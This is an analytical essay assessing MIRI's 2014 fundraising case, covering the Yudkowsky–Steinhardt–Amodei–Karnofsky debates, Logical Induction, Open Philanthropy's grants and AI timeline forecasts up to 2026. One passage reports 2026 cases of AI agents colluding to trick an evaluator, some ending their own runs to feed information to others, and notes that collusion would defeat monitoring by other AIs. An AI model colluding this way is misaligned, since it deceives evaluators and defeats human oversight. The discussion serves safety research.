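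Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy, and at first can do so only by making them smile. It passes 10,000 tests, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly and covers everything with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI would need a detailed model of human happiness to make people smile at all. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiling and happiness, but the programmers would have misunderstood the AI, because they had seen only its behaviour and not its goal. An AI that believes things fall upwards can correct itself when its predictions fail, but he said "reality doesn't bite back" when an AI has the wrong goal.

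Steinhardt thought that an AI would learn what people really want, if only to predict them, but that this concept might be one of a thousand, with no special connection to its actions. Yudkowsky doubted that it would learn even the concept. He argued that an AI that wanted paperclips would need to know how to fool people, but not what they would want if they reasoned better. Present-day language models are evidence against this, because they can explain why a forced smile is not happiness, and nobody had to define happiness for them. But Steinhardt's caveat still applies, because a model that can describe human values may not act on them.

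In the transcript, Yudkowsky guessed that 10% of the work would be specifying how the AI should decide what to value, and 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that this specification kept working as the AI improved itself. This helps explain why MIRI put so much effort into self-modification and comparatively little into the content of the goals.

### Karnofsky's "tool" AI

Karnofsky had already objected in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that the whole approach might make matters worse. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built what it believed to be a Friendly AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched it on. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers keep finding errors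 in security proofs, or in the definitions of security they use, even after decades of work. He thought complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky proposed a different kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent AI could also work as a tool, and that it would have no reason to trick anyone, since it would not be trying to achieve anything. He thought it could also help researchers work out how to make an agent safe, which might make their earlier theory unnecessary.

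Yudkowsky replied that a tool would need much of the same research. Google Maps can show a route that a driver understands, but a tool might recommend a DNA sequence to cure cancer that no human could check. Its designers would then have to specify what counts as a good explanation. If they told it to prefer predictions that come true, it might tell a patient that death was certain, and the patient's despair would make the prediction correct. He also disputed that software naturally gives advice. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy and sell shares without anyone's approval.

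Muehlhauser agreed with Karnofsky that Friendly AI was very hard, and added more ways it could fail. But he thought an AI built without an effort to make it friendly would almost certainly be unfriendly, so even a limited reduction in the risk was worth having. In his view, Karnofsky's first objection therefore depended on whether tools were a better option. He also conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague.

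Developers have since done roughly what each man predicted. They first released language models that answer questions, which is close to Karnofsky's tool, and then connected them to other software so they could act. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes agents based on these models as moving out of the chat window and "into the wild". This supports Yudkowsky's view that people would not be content with advice. But Karnofsky had also considered that people might rush to build agents, and he doubted that anyone rushing would slow down to apply a theory of friendliness. MIRI needed to answer that objection too.

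### Proof or statistics?

In October 2013 Steinhardt said that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and that statistical methods could be very robust. He also doubted that developers had to build safety in from the start, and thought that with more technical work on safety they could add it later. Amodei asked why an AI would be dangerous just because it included a system for recognising images, which nobody designs with safety in mind. He suspected that many badly designed AIs would fail to work before they could do much harm.

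Yudkowsky said he would accept such a part if it only supplied information. He worried about the parts that set policy or rewrite the system, where one error could permanently change its purpose. He trusted a statistical guarantee for new cases drawn from the same source as the tests, but a superintelligence would face situations unlike any of its tests. He wanted the AI to reason about the outside world with probabilities rather than theorems, but to have something like a proof that it would keep reasoning well each time it modified itself. Muehlhauser compared this with a Mars rover, whose engineers prove some properties of the software and test others, though he thought a superintelligence would be much harder.

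The argument about changed circumstances is good, and it does not depend on logic. It applies to any AI that people judge by its past behaviour. It is a reason not to rely on tests, but it doesn't show that anyone could prove what tests leave uncertain.

Both men also admitted a limit to the research that "Why MIRI?" does not mention. Yudkowsky told the others he had never had much hope of making an AI project's machine safe by handing the project a set of results 30 years later. The project would have to take safety seriously from the beginning. Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was "probably some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would be very different from a design planned for safety. So even if MIRI solved its research problems, the solutions would help only if a careful group built general AI first by a harder route, or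 if other groups agreed to wait.

Muehlhauser gave other reasons for technical work besides its appeal to outside mathematicians. He thought nobody else would do it. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a Friendly AI, such as how many nearly friendly designs would be worse than an AI that only makes paperclips. Technical problems also attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and he was recruiting some workshop guests to a reading group on Bostrom's draft. A donor could accept most of these reasons without believing anyone would ever use the theorems in a real AI.

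Nobody in the conversation knew which methods would succeed. Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky was referring mainly to the older enthusiasm for networks that nobody understood, and he thought researchers now preferred methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. The systems that followed were enormous neural networks, and researchers still only partly understand their internals.

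### What became of the programme

MIRI's best-known mathematical result, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), came two years after the post. It describes how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory cannot help, because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper's algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits. The paper proves from this condition alone that the algorithm's beliefs become consistent in the limit, that it learns patterns long before it can prove them, and that it comes to trust its future beliefs without running into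 the paradoxes of self-reference.

This was progress on a problem close to the Löbian obstacle, because a reasoner that uses probabilities can trust itself in a way that a proof system cannot. But Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, it does not make decisions, and most of its good properties appear only after an unspecified and possibly very long time.

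Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, arranged reviews of five of the best papers and results that MIRI produced in 2015 and 2016. It supported the institute despite "strong reservations" about its research. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy recalled that it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach relative to others and had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge.

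Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained in 2017 his own doubts about highly reliable agent design, MIRI's attempt to describe in a complete and principled way how an AI should reason and decide. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms of this kind had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix its problems. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about the work, although some reviewers thought individual papers were novel and impressive. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He gave about a 10% chance that MIRI's research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He still wanted it to continue, partly because nobody else was likely to do it and partly because he respected the judgment of MIRI's staff.

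Soares replied that MIRI wanted to avoid early mistakes that look small but become very hard to undo, and did not expect to prove an AI safe or free of bugs. He compared such mistakes to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws. This aim is more modest and easier to defend than a proof of friendliness, but success is harder to recognise because nobody can point to the mistakes that a better theory prevented.

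MIRI then changed course several times. In 2018 Soares announced that it had begun new lines of research alongside the old ones and would keep most of its results private by default, so outsiders could no longer judge much of its progress. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. In 2014 Muehlhauser had told donors that the research was tractable and might need several decades. By 2024 MIRI's leaders had not concluded that the problems were unsolvable, but they did not expect to have that long to solve them.

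### Have the problems gone away?

Leading AI companies in 2026 train a neural network on an enormous amount of text, then reward the answers and actions that people, automatic checks or other models rate highly, often with written principles as a guide. They test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. They do not derive its goals from axioms. This approach is much closer to what Steinhardt and Dewey recommended than to MIRI's programme, and it has produced very capable systems that mostly do what their users ask.

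Someone could reasonably conclude that the old problems came from a mistaken picture of AI. Engineers can trust a new model without a theorem, just as people can use their own reasoning without proving it sound. Even in theory, the obstacle may apply only to trust that depends on proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a reasoner that estimates quantities from arguments short of proof and revises its estimates when it encounters better ones. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent such a reasoner from trusting itself.

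The other reading is that the companies have worked around the problems without solving them. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from Anthropic's 2026 report on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about the ability of recent models to "accelerate their own development". If models help to build their successors, people need a reason to expect that each new model will have good goals. At present they rely mainly on how the model behaves in tests and on partial evidence about its internals, so Yudkowsky's worry about changed circumstances still applies. The Löbian obstacle seems to matter little for these systems, but the practical question that led MIRI to study it matters more than it did in 2014.

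Researchers now also want to prevent AIs from cooperating in some cases. Safety methods in which one AI checks another would fail if the two colluded. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, some of them ending their own runs to get information for the others. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other, and they suggest that developers should control how much their AIs can find out.

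## Was the work urgent and uncrowded, and was MIRI the place to give?

In his post for MIRI, Muehlhauser argued that Friendly AI research might be too urgent to put off. He said that smarter-than-human AI could arrive before 2050 and with little warning, and that the mathematics might take decades because each result builds on earlier ones. A donor who believed the research could succeed, but who held the money for ten years until people knew more about the machines it would apply to, might therefore give too late.

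### Forecasts in 2014 and in 2026

In the best-known survey of the time, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and thought it 75% likely that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. Muehlhauser summarised such answers fairly, since an even chance by 2040 plus up to 30 more years gives a date between 2040 and 2070. But two of the four groups had attended conferences on general AI or on the theory of AI, and people who go to such conferences probably expect such machines sooner than their colleagues. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the median date for an even chance was 2050.

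Muehlhauser trusted forecasts less than the post suggests. Eleven months earlier, in *When will AI be created?* (2013), he had concluded that nobody could reasonably be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Armstrong and Sotala had reviewed 95 past predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which MIRI published, and found that the experts contradicted each other and did not stand out from the amateurs. This uncertainty is a better argument for urgency than any median date, because someone who cannot rule out 2030 has a reason to start early even if 2060 seems more likely.

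Expert forecasts kept changing. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace, who had interviewed GiveWell's Berger for MIRI in 2014, and several colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

Forecasters now argue mostly from measurements of AI systems. METR, a non-profit that tests these systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, doubles about every 3.6 months, and has reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve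 software, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work, because the people METR times are more like new hires unfamiliar with the project, and ordinary work is messier than the tests.

Some forecasters expect very little further delay. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AIs will probably become such good researchers in 2027 that a company would choose them over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. In August, even the most bullish of them gave the first milestone only an even chance of being reached before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR's *Independent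 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

There is also evidence on the other side. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models, and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

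A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's rate. Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly than that at real work, so the delay could be several times longer. But even a ten-year delay would put smarter-than-human AI well before 2050. Muehlhauser's "if not sooner" has turned out to be the most important part of his forecast. MIRI's expectations have moved much further than the surveys. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026), Soares, now MIRI's president, believes AI could cause human extinction within the next decade.

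### Would the mathematics take decades?

The claim that a theory of Friendly AI would take decades supported an early start only for someone who expected AI around the middle of the century. Suppose the theory needs 30 years of sequential work. Researchers who start in 2014 finish in 2044, and those who start in 2024 finish in 2054. The ten-year delay matters only if AI arrives between those dates. If it arrives in 2070, both groups finish in time, and if it arrives in 2030, neither does. Someone who expected AI by 2030 needed a quicker plan, or had to hope that half a theory would be useful. MIRI's leaders eventually reached much the same conclusion when they put policy ahead of research.

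Muehlhauser's only evidence for "several decades" was the general experience of mathematicians. The history of Löb's theorem, MIRI's favourite, fits his claim, since Löb proved it 24 years after Gödel's incompleteness theorems and nobody applied it to self-modifying machines until much later. But for most of that time nobody was trying to, and when people did try, they sometimes moved fast. In the October 2013 conversation transcribed in MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser mentions that Paul Christiano's method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements came out of a November 2012 workshop. *Logical Induction*, a much more complete answer to a related problem, followed in under four years.

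Karnofsky had a different reason for waiting. In 2012 he compared some of the institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use", and thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. In October 2013 he argued that if the hard problems did prove relevant, people would solve them best later, with the help of advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied, in the summary MIRI published, that development might go so fast that there would be no time to use the tools once they were good. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that was both extremely helpful with these problems and safe.

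In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In October Anthropic announced that one of its models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. Mathematicians had worked on both questions for decades, so how long people once took to find a proof is no longer a good guide to how long the next one will take. MIRI might have lost very little if it had written down a precise conjecture in 2014 and waited to prove it.

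Both problems had exact statements before any AI worked on them, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Friendly AI had few problems of this kind. Yudkowsky told the group in 2013 that his next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description would be enough, because academics know how to turn one into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to make a problem so precise that it was already 50% or 80% solved before anyone else could take it on.

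His percentages put a rough limit on how much an AI mathematician can speed up such research. If stating the problems takes 50–80% of 30 years, and AI does all the rest instantly, the work still takes 15 to 24 years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because fast proofs also help people state problems. FairBot's designers, for example, found its flaw by working out what it would do, and then defined PrudentBot. A researcher who can test ten definitions in an afternoon will find the bad ones sooner. But no proof can show that a definition of "safe" covers everything people care about.

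AI systems are improving at this kind of judgment too, though from a lower level. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, a fairly similar task because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year ago.

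Karnofsky was therefore right that later tools would make much of the mathematics easier. Yudkowsky also had a point about time. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right, only a year or two will separate the first AIs that can prove famous theorems from AIs that can take over AI research. Yudkowsky's worry about trusting the tools hardly applies to proofs, which a simple program can check, but it does apply to advice about which problem to solve. Steinhardt predicted in the same conversation that AIs below human level would not much affect the development of later ones, and this has held up worse than either of the other two men's claims. In hindsight, the best argument for starting in 2014 was that somebody had to find the right questions, which favours spending the money on something other than paying mathematicians to prove theorems.

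MIRI also risked choosing questions about the wrong machines. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, his study of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) chose to focus mainly on what machines would be able to do rather than how they would do it. This is sensible for a funder that wants to know when the danger might come, but a theorist also has to guess how the machines will work, which is harder the further away they are.

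### From fewer than five researchers to hundreds

Muehlhauser had used the figure of fewer than five researchers before. He told Gizmodo that he had first assumed such an important problem would have hundreds of millions of dollars in funding, then learned to his "shock and horror" that fewer than five people in the world studied it full time. He learned this before April 2011, when he quit his job in Los Angeles to become an intern at the institute. He may have repeated the figure in 2014 because the field had not grown in three years, or because he had not counted again. Either way, it was about right if "Friendly AI research" meant the kind of theory that MIRI did.

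In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, a writer on the EA Forum, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. One more researcher adds 20% to a field of five but less than 0.2% to a field of 600. People usually do the most promising work first, so a newcomer to a large field tends to get a less promising project, or one that somebody else would have done anyway. If every doubling of a field brings the same amount of progress, as is commonly assumed for simplicity, an extra researcher contributes about 1/120 as much to a field of 600 as to a field of five.

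This assumes that nothing else has changed, but much has. Experienced researchers can now supervise beginners, and researchers can experiment on systems that behave badly in ways people could only imagine in 2014. Each piece of progress is also more valuable because the danger is nearer. These changes could offset a good part of the factor of 120, though nobody has measured how much.

A field with few workers may also have few good openings. In 2014 a donor could pay a salary, but MIRI still had to find someone able to do the work and give that person a clear problem. Such people were scarce enough that MIRI decided to put recruiting ahead of fundraising. Some people who knew MIRI's problems were also not convinced by them. Steinhardt, who later became a prominent researcher in AI safety, told Muehlhauser in 2013 that he did not think AI researchers generally accepted reflection, a system's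 reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He also said he was not sure mathematicians had the best skills for the job. A donor therefore couldn't tell from the small number of researchers whether the field had been overlooked or sensibly avoided.

Karnofsky and Amodei said in the same conversation that it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky said it was hard. The field's growth since then supports Karnofsky and Amodei's view. But most of the 600 study trained neural networks, and far fewer work on the theory of self-modifying agents that Muehlhauser described. The field may still be uncrowded by his narrow definition, mainly because most researchers doubt that this theory will help.

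### GiveWell's advice in 2012

Even a donor convinced that the cause was urgent and uncrowded needed some reason to trust MIRI with the money. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Besides his objections to its plan for AI, he had a list of complaints about the organisation:

- It had published an enormous amount but had never clearly answered his basic objections.
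- Its well-known supporters, such as the investor Peter Thiel, had not publicly endorsed its specific arguments.
- It had passed up chances to test itself, for example by producing something useful that outsiders could judge.
- Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, without much evidence from their achievements.
- It spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendly AI, such as blog posts and rationality training.
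- In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080.

He thought general competence mattered more for MIRI than for a charity that repeats a proven activity, such as giving out malaria nets, because nobody had ever made a superintelligence safe.

Karnofsky still called reducing existential risk a promising cause, but he rejected the idea that caring about a cause means funding the only organisation that works on it. He advised donors who were set on this cause to consider a donor-advised fund, an account that lets them set money aside for charity and choose the recipient later. They could even put "existential risk" in its name to show that money was waiting for a good organisation. He thought that donors who accepted his criticisms would serve the institute's mission better this way than by giving to it, because the institute would have a reason to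 improve. The reasoning applies directly to "Why MIRI?", in which Muehlhauser argues for the cause at length and then asks readers to fund the institute.

Muehlhauser had read a draft, and replied that the complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He had been in charge for only a few months. He reported that the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly, and had produced a strategic plan and a donor database. When he took over, he had called the institute's advisers, and most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that for almost every management problem, he had read what experts recommended, talked to people who had solved it before, and done what they said.

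He also maintained that the institute could not have made these improvements with the funding it had received in earlier years. Some readers objected that most of them cost very little. Yudkowsky explained that he had never been able to run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it going until it could take a chance on Muehlhauser. If Yudkowsky was right, the institute might have closed before anyone fixed its problems had donors followed Karnofsky's advice a few years earlier. But this is a reason to support an organisation only when somebody there can fix it, and donors in 2010 could not have known that Muehlhauser would arrive.

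By April 2014 several of the complaints were out of date. MIRI had put most of its effort into research since turning to mathematics, and its workshops exposed that research to outsiders. Karnofsky had praised the new leadership in 2012 and said some improvement would not surprise him. His doubts about whether the research was useful remained, since they did not depend on how well MIRI kept its accounts.

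### The funder's change of mind

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, became one of MIRI's largest supporters anyway. It gave $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million over three years in 2017, about $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Including a small grant for a retraining programme, it had given over $14.7 million by July 2022. The 2020 grant alone provided about three times as much per year as MIRI raised in all of 2014.

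The funder made these grants without accepting MIRI's case. In 2017 it explained that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction very positively. The views of most of its advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now had a stronger reason to think that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable, especially because it was so different from other work on AI safety. A funder that spends many millions on a cause can afford to back an approach that will probably fail. A reader of the *Handbook* with $1,000 to give had less reason to spread the risk in this way, though one who maximised expected value might still have chosen the same approach.

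Muehlhauser had joined the same funder when he left MIRI, before the first of these grants, and he later led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. In 2019 he investigated the funder's $55 million grant to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. In 2013 he had listed research on AI strategy among the things that might be better value than Friendly AI research, and he spent much of his later career funding work of that kind. This does not prove that he was wrong to ask for money for MIRI in 2014, when far fewer people worked on AI policy and MIRI had found it hard to hire anyone who could do strategy research well.

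MIRI now spends roughly $5 million to $8 million a year. In December 2025 it opened its first public fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Another funder had promised to match the first $1.6 million. The money would mostly support MIRI's campaign for an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. A donor has to judge whether governments might agree to such a halt and whether MIRI can help persuade them. The progress its mathematicians had made by 2014 is very little evidence about either question.
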